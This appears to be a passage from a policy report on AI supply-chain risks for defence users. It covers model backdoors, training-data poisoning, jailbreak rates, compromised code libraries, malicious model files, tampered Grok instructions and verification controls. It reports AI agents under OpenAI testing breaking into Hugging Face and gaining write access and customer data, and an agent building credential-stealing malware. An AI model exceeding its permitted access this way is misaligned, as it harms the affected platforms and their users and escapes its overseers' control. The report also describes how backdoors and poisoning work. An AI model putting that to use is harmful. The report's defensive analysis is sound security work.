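In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their working material. In a simulated office, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and passed on login details. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

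These are failures to resist crafted input, not evidence that DeepSeek planted anything, and not every Chinese model shares them. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, a newer model from another Chinese developer. When software searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American models whose weights are private. CAISI tested those American models with their suppliers' extra filters on and GLM-5.2 as bare weights. This reflects what a buyer would get, but the filters may account for part of the American models' lead.

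CAISI measured political bias by asking questions about China and counting how often the answers matched the Communist Party's misleading claims. DeepSeek V3.1 matched them in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI later used a larger set of questions and found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. An English-only acceptance test would therefore understate the bias an intelligence analyst working in Chinese would encounter.

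Censorship can also be mistaken for caution when a model refuses a request. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with propaganda, included 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. A model that screens out false claims should treat these like other factual political claims. The test's designers concluded that censorship explained part of the Chinese models' reluctance to write about politics.

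Political interests also surround CAISI. It carried out the DeepSeek evaluation under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the result as a comparison of American and "adversary AI". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that an independent index does not support CAISI's claim of a widening gap between American and Chinese models. That dispute is about capability, not security. The favourable findings on GLM-5.2 also make it less likely that CAISI simply reports whatever suits the US government.

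CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro do not list any search for hidden triggers, so a ministry could not cite either report as evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

### Rival explanations for the insecure code

Some readers have treated the coding results as signs of hostile intent. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, linked CrowdStrike's findings to "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" in a policy brief a week after they appeared (FDD, 2025). CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. The AI researcher Lennart Heim told Fox News that the Booz Allen study was credible, but he found it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had planted these particular triggers. At least three other causes could produce the same results.

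**Side effects of censorship training.** Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so developers have reason to train models to avoid certain subjects. CrowdStrike suggests that this training may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that the association then made its work on unrelated tasks worse. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment. It would explain the results for Tibet and Falun Gong, and perhaps those for Islamic State, since training is likely to portray that group negatively too. It is a less plausible explanation for Qwen's result, because a US federal agency is not a banned subject in China.

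To tell whether the flaws are a side effect of censorship or the result of a planted trigger, testers could weaken the censorship inside the model and see whether the code improves. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) offers a possible method. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with Chinese government positions in DeepSeek-R1 and another in Qwen3. They then strengthened or weakened each pattern while the model answered 30 questions on sensitive subjects. Testers could do the same while R1 writes code for a Tibetan user. If censorship causes the flaws, they should become rarer as the pattern weakens, whereas a separately planted trigger would probably still work.

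**Sensitivity to any change of prompt.** Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that Booz Allen had added unnatural political keywords to its prompts, which can change a model's output by themselves. Mentioning a government agency might also lead a model to write a longer program with more features, and therefore more room for mistakes.

If Qwen's code also got worse whenever the prompt instead named a similar body, such as a Canadian agency, a French ministry or a Chinese one, the US government would not be the trigger. Booz Allen ran prompts naming a Chinese government agency, a restaurant and a football club, but did not publish how secure the code was. Those figures would show more about the 130% rise than another thousand trials of the original prompt.

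Olejnik doubts that a real official would tell a model who employs him. Heim answers that coding agents increasingly read whole projects, and a licence notice at the top of a file may name the agency that owns it. The agency's name can therefore reach the model even if no user types it.

In a small sample, a gap in results may be due to luck. Testers can rule this out by choosing the phrases in advance, using new tasks and running many more trials. A gap that arose by chance should then shrink towards zero, while a planted trigger should keep working at about the same rate.

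If a gap survived all three checks and appeared only for US agencies, sabotage would be a serious possibility. The type of flaw would then be more useful evidence than the size of the effect. An attacker needs to know what to look for in the finished software, so the same exploitable flaw in many programs would be more suspicious than a mix of common mistakes. Planted triggers in the experiments on agents often worked more than 90% of the time, while the mention of Tibet changed the outcome in about 8 answers out of 100, but an attacker might choose a weak effect to avoid suspicion.

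These audits cannot rule out a backdoor either, since Booz Allen tried only 27 versions of its prompt and CrowdStrike only 121. Whatever the cause, contractors who find that a model writes less secure code for their kind of work have reason to choose another model or check the code more closely.

### Hosted services and downloaded weights

Warnings about "Chinese AI" often combine the risks of a Chinese company's hosted service with those of its published weights. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that DeepSeek's hosted service stores users' data in China, where the law obliges companies to cooperate with the intelligence agencies. DeepSeek's login page also contained code linked to the state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile.

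The word "backdoor" adds to the confusion because it can also mean ordinary software that can pass on users' data, rather than behaviour trained into a model. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* uses the word in this sense when it describes an apparent hidden backdoor in DeepSeek's code with links to servers controlled by the Chinese government.

A file of weights cannot open a network connection by itself. If the ministry runs it on a closed network with software it trusts, the prompts stay there. But an agent with internet access can send data out through the software around the model, and researchers have planted backdoors that make agents do this. An intermediate option is for a Western cloud firm to run the Chinese weights.

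| Where the model runs | Who receives the prompts | Who can replace the model | Behaviour trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese developer's service | The developer, and the Chinese state if it demands them | The developer | Remains, and the developer can add filters |
| A Western cloud firm | The cloud firm | The cloud firm | Remains |
| The ministry's closed network | Nobody outside | The ministry or its contractor | Remains |

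Test results for a model hosted on one system may not hold when it is hosted on another. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that the developer's service might give different results, especially on security.

Booz Allen's accounts of its own test differ on how the team accessed the models. Its published methods mention both online access and locally hosted copies, but a representative told Fox News that the team had reached the Chinese models online. Heim said that models accessed online may be more prone to bias. Some of the refusals could therefore have come from filters on a hosted service, and a contractor running the downloaded weights might not see those refusals.

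### Chinese models under other names

A ministry that never orders a Chinese model may still receive one, because other firms build on Chinese weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, found that Alibaba's Qwen was the largest model family on Hugging Face, with over 100,000 derivatives in March 2026. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. According to Fox News, the investor Martin Casado guessed in November 2025 that there was an 80% chance a start-up was using a Chinese open-source model, but this is his impression, not a survey result. Counts of downloads and derivatives are also weak evidence of how many products are in service, since many copies are experiments.

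Established products also use Chinese base models, and customers cannot always tell from a product's name. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 and faced criticism for it in March 2026, Semafor reports.

The same thing could happen with the staff assistant. A small software firm downloads Qwen, fine-tunes it on examples of military writing and gives it a new name. A larger British contractor licenses the result, adds a document library and sells the package to the ministry. The ministry's contract names the contractor, which may know the model only by its new name. An "AI bill of materials", a list of a product's components, would include Qwen only if the small firm had declared it.

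Even a declared base can leave out part of a model's origins, because the model may also have been trained on another model's answers. DeepSeek published smaller versions of R1 by training existing models on R1's output. CrowdStrike tested one whose name indicates a base from American company Meta's Llama family, and found largely the same biases as in the full R1, often more extreme.

CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, got the opposite result. It trained a model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, then compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. According to Semafor, the new model did not inherit the censorship. It acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, for instance, which the DeepSeek model denied. The study covers one pair of models and does not explain why the censorship did not carry over. CTGT sells models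 made by this method, though it does not base them on Chinese models. The two results together mean that a buyer cannot know whether a derivative model has inherited a bias without testing it.

A buyer with access to a model's weights could compare them with those of published Chinese models. Close similarity would reveal a model fine-tuned from one of them. The comparison would miss a model that was trained on a Chinese model's answers but whose weights came from a different base. It would also miss the use of Qwen3-Coder by a contractor's programmers to write the software around the drone-footage model, because the delivered product would contain the code but no Chinese weights.

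## Recorded attacks on models, code libraries and updates

Most publicly known attacks on AI supply chains have targeted the software around a model rather than its weights. The attackers usually wanted passwords, access keys or free computing power. Very few cases involve a change in how a model behaves, and the evidence for one of the best known of these is weak.

### SolarWinds and the valid signature

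In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the American company SolarWinds. They had broken into the system SolarWinds used to build its software, and they added their code before the company signed the updates. SolarWinds therefore unknowingly gave the infected updates valid signatures.

Up to 18,000 customers installed a tampered version of SolarWinds' Orion software. The attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, picked a small number of them for further spying. In February 2021 the White House put that number at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The first tampered updates went out in March 2020, and the security firm FireEye discovered them about nine months later, in December. The code waited up to two weeks after installation before contacting the attackers, so a customer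 who tried the update on a test machine for a week could have seen nothing wrong.

The Pentagon used SolarWinds products but said in December 2020 that it had found no evidence of a compromise on its networks. The Department of Energy, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, found the malware but said it had reached only business networks and had not affected national security work.

The attack did not involve an AI model, but the same method would work on one. An attacker who gained access to the computers where the contractor trains the drone-footage model could replace the weights before the contractor signed them, and the ministry would receive a backdoored model with a valid signature.

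### Malicious code in an image-recognition package

Ultralytics publishes YOLO, a widely used family of models that find objects in images, and a package of code for training and running them. A contractor could easily build the drone-footage model on YOLO. In December 2024 attackers put malicious code into several versions of the package on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Computers that installed these versions began mining cryptocurrency for the attackers.

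The first malicious version stayed available for about 12 hours. The project's own automated release system had published it, so a record of its origin would have correctly pointed to Ultralytics. A few days later, the attackers published more malicious versions using an old access token that the project had not cancelled. PyPI published an analysis of the attack the following week.

The mining program did not alter YOLO's weights, and a model trained with the package would have worked as usual. But code that can start a mining program can also copy the training images or interfere with training. There is no public evidence that a defence contractor installed the malicious versions, and download counts do not show who installed them.

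### Two attacks on LiteLLM in one year

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use models from many suppliers through a single gateway. If a contractor put it between the staff assistant and the models that answer questions, the ministry could change suppliers without rewriting the assistant, and so would depend less on any one of them. But the gateway would also hold the access keys for all the suppliers, which would make it an attractive target.

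On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy, a tool that developers use to scan software for security flaws. The malware ran as soon as someone installed the package and sent passwords, keys and files to the attackers.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions of LiteLLM before it blocked them, 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would come to roughly 260,000 installs in that time, so nearly half of all installs fetched the malicious code. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs take the newest version without anyone choosing it, which makes them unverified updates.

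*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and its technology chief, Jaff, gives an exposure time of about 40 minutes, much shorter than PyPI's figure. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the servers and received its first report from a user only after 79 minutes.

Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* credits researchers at FutureSearch with discovering the malware, which accidentally kept starting copies of itself until it crashed their system. About an hour later, the attackers used automated accounts to fill the public discussion of the problem with spam, then closed the discussion using a maintainer's hijacked account.

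The largest estimate of the damage is more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines (automated systems that build and test programs). It comes from the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents. The pipeline figure is more than three times PyPI's download count. One download can serve several pipelines, but the estimate may also include pipelines that could have installed the malicious versions and did not. Neither count shows whether the victims included any armed force or defence firm.

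After the attack, the company published checksums for the releases it had audited, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. On 30 March the company released a clean version from a rebuilt release system with stronger security checks.

LiteLLM reported that on 21 October 2026, less than seven months later, its rebuilt release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version that stole credentials and loaded tools for controlling the computer remotely. After attackers used a stolen token to upload malicious versions in March, LiteLLM had adopted a publishing method that lets users see whether a release came from the project's usual system. That check would not have exposed the October release, which did come from the usual system, just as the signature had not exposed the SolarWinds update.

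LiteLLM says the October attacker had to get past several independent controls. It contained the incident the same day, and the attack did not affect customers who ran its private enterprise release. Two days later the company published a corrected account because some of its first-day assumptions were wrong or incomplete. A ministry that had to decide within hours whether to disconnect the staff assistant would have relied on the uncorrected account.

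A third attack that year affected software from the French AI model developer Mistral. In May 2026 the security firm Aikido found malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, one of which was Mistral's official library for connecting to its models. Using fewer outside packages reduces a gateway's exposure to such attacks. LiteLLM also connects to Mistral's models, but it was unaffected because its developers wrote that connection themselves instead of using Mistral's library.

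### Bad updates that nobody planned

Even at LiteLLM, most problems have not been attacks. Its incident reports for January to September 2026 describe at least eleven accidental faults. A July version broke a money-saving feature, which doubled or tripled some customers' daily spending, but its answers were still correct. Customers who tested only the quality of the answers would have approved it.

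Another fault, in a version released in September, appeared only when a model supplier kept failing while a separate data store was unreachable. The gateway then used more and more memory until one customer's platform went down. An ordinary acceptance test misses backdoors because it doesn't reproduce the conditions that trigger them, and it would have missed this fault for the same reason.

Engineers traced the September fault to a change in one line of code. If the contractor retrains the drone-footage model and it starts missing trucks, there will be no such line, so it will be harder to tell whether the bad update was an accident.

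### Model files that attack the computer

A malicious model file attacks the computer that opens it. Some common formats for storing models can hold code as well as weights, and the computer runs that code when it loads the file. An attacker could steal passwords this way before anyone uses the model. A backdoor, by contrast, is part of the model's behaviour and does no harm when the file is loaded.

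Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* describes a 2021 demonstration called EvilModel, in which researchers hid pieces of malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights. The model worked almost as well as before, and the malware could do nothing until another program extracted and ran it.

| | Malicious code in the file | Malware stored in the weights | Backdoor in the model's behaviour |
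|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Someone loads the file | Another program extracts the malware | The trigger appears in an input |
| What it harms first | The computer and its network | The computer and its network | Whoever relies on the answers |
| Drone-footage model | Copies passwords from the analyst's computer | Does the same, with help from a second program | Ignores a vehicle with a certain roof marking |

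Public counts of "malicious models" mostly cover models whose files contain malicious code. Verma and Patel cite a study by the security firm JFrog that found such code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or about 1 in 2,500. A scan for malicious code would not detect a backdoor in a model's behaviour, so this figure does not estimate how many models have one.

Verma and Patel work for Trend Micro, which sells protection against such attacks, and their list of real-world cases should be read with some care. A 2023 entry says that attackers distributed backdoored models through trusted channels. The underlying case study, from the American research organisation MITRE, describes Trend Micro researchers finding poorly protected stores of models. An attacker could have replaced those models, but the case study does not identify anyone who received a replacement.

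On 24 November 2026 a new account uploaded what appeared to be a version of Meta's Llama model to Hugging Face, but the files contained a program for stealing credentials and no usable weights. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog traced the upload to an AI agent directed by an unidentified person. The agent tested the malware on its own machine 14 seconds after uploading it, and in doing so published its own access keys.

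Five hours later the same account uploaded a second fake model, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The platform disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the malware had sent back data from a real victim. A contractor who picked a base model by name might still have downloaded the fake before then.

### Whether intruders altered models on Hugging Face

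A break-in at a model library could be more serious than a fake upload, because an intruder might alter genuine models that people already trust. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems and remained active there for about two and a half days.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It made a stronger claim about the company's own software packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run), which it said were "verified clean". The disclosure does not describe a comparison of every hosted model file with an earlier copy, so its finding about models depends on how completely the company's records captured what the agents did.

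To reconstruct the intruders' activity, Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and used language models to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried hosted commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that CAISI had assessed, on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log did not leave the company.

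The episode is a small example of supplier dependence. The hosted services were running normally, but their suppliers' rules made them useless for an urgent and legitimate task. A ministry investigating an attack on its network could face the same problem. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before an incident. It solved its own problem with a model trained in China, which some defence organisations would not be allowed to use.

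The company's fuller report on 27 July showed that the agents had gone further than the first notice suggested. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that they had obtained write permissions and reached a small number of source-code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no unauthorised code changes and no altered packages or container images distributed to users. It also found no changes to its databases, but that finding covers only the machines it examined.

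So the agents had permission to change at least some material, but the company found no sign that they had changed anything that reached users. OpenAI believes the agents were looking for solutions to the test they had been set. An intruder who wanted to plant a backdoor would have had more reason to use those permissions and hide the traces. A ministry that had recorded a model's checksum before July could check whether that model had changed by comparing the recorded checksum with the current file's.

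### The claim about DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne offer one case as proof that attacks on model integrity already happen outside the laboratory. They write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories that the model used for training. Users could then get past the model's safeguards. Their only source for this is an article Pliny wrote with one other person, so the main evidence for the attack comes from the person who claims to have carried it out.

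For the claim to be true, the text must have entered R1's training data, R1 must have learned from it, and the safeguards must have failed for that reason. DeepSeek has not released the training data, so outsiders cannot check the first condition directly, and a successful jailbreak does not establish the other two conditions. CAISI found a DeepSeek model easy to jailbreak, so Pliny's wording might have worked on R1 even if it was not in the training data. If a tester had web search switched on, the model could also have retrieved the text while answering, which would make the text a hidden instruction rather than a backdoor.

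Because R1's weights are public, other researchers could test the claim without DeepSeek's help. They would run the model offline and try the wording that Pliny published, then similar wordings that have never appeared online. If only the published wording worked, R1 probably learned it in training. They could also try the published wording on a model that finished training before it appeared. If it worked there too, it would be an ordinary jailbreak.

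The experiment with 250 poisoned documents makes such an attack more plausible but does not show that poisoned web text can remove safeguards. Until someone runs a test like the one above, the R1 case is best treated as a credible claim by an interested party.

Even if the claim is true, the effect on a defence user would be limited. Someone has to give the model the special text, and headquarters staff have little reason to attack their own assistant, so an enemy would need to get the text into a document that the assistant reads. There is no public sign that this has happened.

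### The change to Grok's instructions

The evidence for the change to Grok in May 2025 is much better, because its supplier, xAI, confirmed it. On 14 May the chatbot, which ran on the social network X, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions on unrelated subjects, including baseball. Users noticed within hours. xAI announced the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's standing instructions early on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review process, and xAI did not name the person who made it.

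The failure came from an update that delivered a new instruction to everyone through xAI's own service. The weights stayed the same, so a detector that examined them would have found nothing, and a signature on the model file would still have been valid.

An xAI employee had made a similar change in February 2025, instructing Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found that instruction by asking Grok for its instructions. After the May incident, xAI began publishing them, which helps outsiders notice changes as long as the published version is the one in use.

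Company approval would not have been a sufficient safeguard either. In July 2025 a routine xAI update, with no intruder involved, led Grok to post antisemitic messages for about 16 hours.

The Pentagon did not add Grok to GenAI.mil until August 2026, so neither the May nor the July incident reached staff through that portal. A government version may have separate instructions. But anyone able to edit a hosted assistant's instructions could make a change that is harder to notice, such as adding a sentence that tells it to leave a certain unit's fuel shortages out of its summaries for staff. The May change was easy to spot because the answers had nothing to do with the questions, whereas a missing line in a summary would look like an ordinary oversight.

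### No confirmed backdoor in a defence network

No government, armed force or supplier appears to have publicly confirmed finding a backdoored model in a defence network. Banerjee and Aarne, who want the US government to take the threat more seriously, use the R1 claim as their real-world example. They would have had good reason to cite a military case if they had known of one.

Such cases may exist but be secret or undetected. A ministry that found a backdoor would probably classify the discovery to protect its methods and avoid alerting the attacker. A supplier might keep quiet to protect its business. The incidents that did become public all left signs that people could notice without looking for a backdoor.

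| Incident | Time before anyone noticed | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds (2020) | About nine months | An unfamiliar phone registered to a FireEye employee's account |
| Ultralytics (2024), first malicious version | Less than a day | Code in the package that was missing from the project's public source |
| Grok (May 2025) | A few hours | Answers about an unrelated subject |
| LiteLLM (March 2026) | Little more than an hour | A crashed computer |

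A well-made backdoor in the drone-footage model would crash nothing and contact nobody, and a missed vehicle would look like an ordinary error.

The lack of public cases is strong evidence against backdoors only if backdoors are likely to come to light. If ten models in defence networks were backdoored and each had a 5% chance of becoming public within a year, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 60%, so a year without public cases would be weak evidence that no backdoors exist. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of hearing about none would fall to about 1 in 1,000. The detection trials suggest that a skilled attacker's backdoor has a low chance of becoming public. There has also been little time for discoveries, since GenAI.mil opened only in December 2025 and SolarWinds customers took nine months to learn of a compromise in ordinary software.

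The other explanation is that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. The March attack on LiteLLM put credential-stealing code on users' machines within minutes, and each stolen key could be used immediately. Someone who poisons training data may wait months for a new model, cannot be sure that it was trained on the poisoned data, and then has to deliver the trigger. For a criminal who wants money or a spy who wants documents, stealing passwords is the better choice. The recorded cases fit this explanation well, because the attackers in the package compromises went for credentials or computing power even when they had reached software used to build and run AI.

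This explanation is strongest for systems connected to the internet. On a closed network, malware that steals passwords can't easily send them out, and the attacker can't use them to log in from outside. A backdoor works without a connection, so the easier methods are least useful against the systems where a backdoor could do the most military damage. There is almost no public information about those systems.

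## Technical controls on models and their updates

A ministry can check a model's files, the supplier's records of how it made the model, the training itself, or the finished model's behaviour. File checks are quick and give a definite answer, but they cannot show how a model will behave. Behavioural tests can show this, but only for the inputs testers try.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly build a second file with the same checksum. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size.

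Suppose an administrator carries the drone-footage model to the closed network, calculates its hash there and gets the value the contractor published. The file has then arrived intact, unless an intruder controlled the contractor's download page and replaced both the file and the published hash. A signature on the hash guards against this if the ministry already has the contractor's public key, because the intruder can calculate a new hash but cannot sign it without the contractor's private key.

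A model usually comes as a folder of files, so the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a common format for signing the whole folder in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing program lists every file with its hash, then signs the list. The list can cover the weights, settings, data sets and tokenizer. If any listed file is changed after signing, verification fails.

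Many publishers sign only some of these files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through unsigned templates, the text that software wraps around a user's question. The attack fails if the publisher signs the whole package and the user's system checks the signature when the model runs. For the staff assistant, the package would include the standing instructions. Staff change the document library too often for the supplier to sign it, so the ministry would have to sign its own approved copies.

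Some signatures are harder to check on closed networks. Sigstore, a signing service popular with open-source projects, gives publishers short-lived certificates and records each signature in a public log, so publishers don't have to protect a key for years. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study, reports that the log does not work on networks without internet access and that users wanted to verify signatures offline. The OpenSSF format also accepts ordinary keys and an organisation's own certificates, which suit closed networks better.

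A signature also has no effect unless someone checks it. The chipmaker NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue in the OpenSSF format, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that enforcing signature checks when a system downloads a model is still manual.

Legitimate changes also break the link to the original signature. If the contractor compresses the drone-footage model to fit a vehicle's computer, the new file has a new hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this gap. The contractor can sign the compressed file, but the ministry has only the contractor's word that it came from the signed original. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some systems combine a base model, add-on weights and prompt templates at run time. Valid signatures on all the parts would not show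 that anyone had tested the combination.

### Records of what went into a model

A signed build record describes how a supplier produced a file. The best-known scheme is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), SLSA records identify the system that built the file, the instructions and settings it followed, and the hashes of the components it used. For the drone-footage model, these components would be the base model and the labelled frames. If an intruder swapped the weights on the contractor's server after training, the hash of the new weights would not match the record.

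The record does not help if an intruder gets into the build system, as happened with LiteLLM's October release. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) also points out that neither a Sigstore signature nor a SLSA record shows which site distributed the file. An attacker could therefore offer a genuine but outdated version with a known flaw, and every signature on it would be valid.

An AI bill of materials records a model's components, purpose, licences, size and testing. It is most useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers found a backdoor in a published base model, a ministry with complete bills for 200 AI products could search them in minutes to find which products used that model. Without the bills, it would have to ask every contractor, and some would not know.

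Complete AI bills of materials are hard to obtain. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a 2024 trial at a multinational software company in which automatic tools could fill in 40% of the fields for other firms' models. Someone would have to ask the supplier about the rest. Automatic tools also repeat the developer's claims and omissions. For example, the generator in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) compiles its bills from what the developer has published about the model.

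Records of training data serve a similar purpose. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires developers to document where public training data came from. It also recommends recording each page's address and the time of collection, because developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If someone reports that a web page carried poisoned text from 3 to 9 May, a developer with good records can check whether it collected the page that week. The records do not identify poisoned data in advance, and a dishonest employee could leave an entry out.

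### File formats that cannot run code

Many developers save models in Pickle, a format that can carry malicious code. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) describes how Hugging Face introduced a safer format, safetensors, and a tool that converts older files to it. But *PickleBall* (2025) found that developers often keep the Pickle file after converting it, and that repositories offering both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month.

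Buyers who accept Pickle files can scan them for malicious code. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three free scanners on 70 malicious and 65 harmless files, all specially made, not counting renamed copies.

| Scanner | Gave a verdict (of 135 files) | Malicious files flagged (of 70) | Harmless files flagged (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 135 | 70 | 60 |
| Fickling | 110 | 60 | 50 |
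| ModelScan | 67 | 22 | 0 |

Fickling flagged every file on which it gave a verdict, and ModelAudit flagged 130 of 135, so rejecting every file without scanning it would have worked almost as well. ModelScan's verdicts were always right, but it failed to finish analysing 48 of the 70 malicious files. A ministry that treated "no finding" as a pass would therefore have accepted most of the malicious files.

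The harmless files that were flagged used features that can run code, so the warnings had some basis. The results might also differ on files from real developers. *DITTO* (2026) describes another weakness: a scanner can miss malicious code because it reads a file differently from the software that later loads it. Refusing Pickle altogether is simpler and safer for a ministry that can require its contractors to deliver safetensors, but it does not protect against backdoors in the weights.

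### Recomputing part of the training

None of these controls would stop an employee who secretly trains a model on poisoned data, because the company itself would sign the resulting model. *Sentry* (2025) cites a 2024 BBC report that TikTok's owner had sacked an intern for sabotaging an AI project.

Auditors can look for this by repeating the training, but repeating all of it would cost as much as the original. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose a cheaper method called Proof-of-Training-Steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed one batch of examples. The auditor checks a step as follows:

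1. The trainer and the auditor start with the same weights.
2. The trainer adjusts all the weights using one batch, then hands over the new weights with a recipe that includes the batch, the settings and the random numbers.
3. The auditor repeats the step from the recipe but adjusts only the model's last layer, or last few layers.
4. The auditor measures the distance between the two versions of those layers and rejects the step if it is above a threshold. Repeated honest runs determine the threshold, since they differ slightly too.

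The calculation for each weight is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient depends on the batch and indicates how the weight should change to reduce the model's error. Suppose a weight starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The trainer claims to have used a clean batch, for which the gradient is 0.20, so the auditor expects an updated weight of 0.480. If the trainer used a poisoned batch with a gradient of 0.35, the reported weight is 0.465. Honest runs on the same hardware might differ by 0.0001, so a gap of 0.015 stands out. The real test combines the gaps for all the weights in the layer.

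The auditor loses nothing by not updating the early layers when checking a single step, because the trainer's and auditor's calculations start from identical weights. Over several steps, the trainer's early layers change while the auditor's stay fixed, so even an honest trainer's results diverge from the auditor's. Detection got worse in one model when Seddik and colleagues checked several steps at once.

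Tests of the method used four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and backdoors that made the models refuse legitimate requests or answer harmful ones. When about 10% of a batch was poisoned, checking the last layer showed a clear difference in three of the four models. In the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, the difference appeared only when 50% was poisoned. Yet Llama was the easiest model to backdoor, with the refusal trigger working 56% of the time at 10% poison and 88% at 25%. An attacker could therefore have planted a strong backdoor in it without failing the last-layer check. Checking a few more layers improved detection. The tests measured how far the weights moved, but not how often an auditor would wrongly accept or reject a step.

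In the best case a check took a third as long as the training step, so checking every step would add about a third to the computing time. Checking a random sample of steps takes less time but is more likely to miss an attack. If an auditor checks one step in ten and an attacker poisons five steps, there is a 59% chance that the auditor checks none of the five.

The method requires the auditor to have the same hardware as the trainer and access to all the training data. It is also poorly suited to LoRA, which many contractors use for fine-tuning, and nobody has yet shown that it works on large models or during base training.

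The design leaves two gaps that better hardware would not close. First, the auditor compares only the last layers, so a trainer who updated those honestly and tampered with the early ones would pass. The tests did not include this attack, only swapped-in poisoned batches and hidden extra training steps. Second, the check shows only that the trainer used the declared data. If that data contains a poisoned web page that nobody noticed, the auditor trains on it too and gets the same weights.

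A supplier may refuse to show an auditor its data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a trainer prove that it followed agreed rules without disclosing the data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested a similar approach in 2022.

### Bringing an update onto a closed network

In joint guidance updated in March 2026, the cyber security agencies of eight countries, including Australia, Britain and the United States, advise organisations to keep a register of approved model versions. Organisations should verify and test every new version before adding it. For the drone-footage model, a careful process could have seven stages:

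1. **Import.** The contractor delivers the complete package with its signature, bill of materials and a note of what has changed. An administrator copies it to a machine set aside for incoming files.
2. **Quarantine.** That machine has no link to the live system. Software on it scans the package for malware and rejects any file format that can run code.
3. **Origin check.** Staff verify the signature and the hashes. They also confirm that the version is newer than the one in use, so that nobody can pass off an old, flawed release as an update.
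4. **Comparison.** The old and new versions process the same fixed test set. The ministry keeps these frames secret, because a contractor who had them could train the model to pass.
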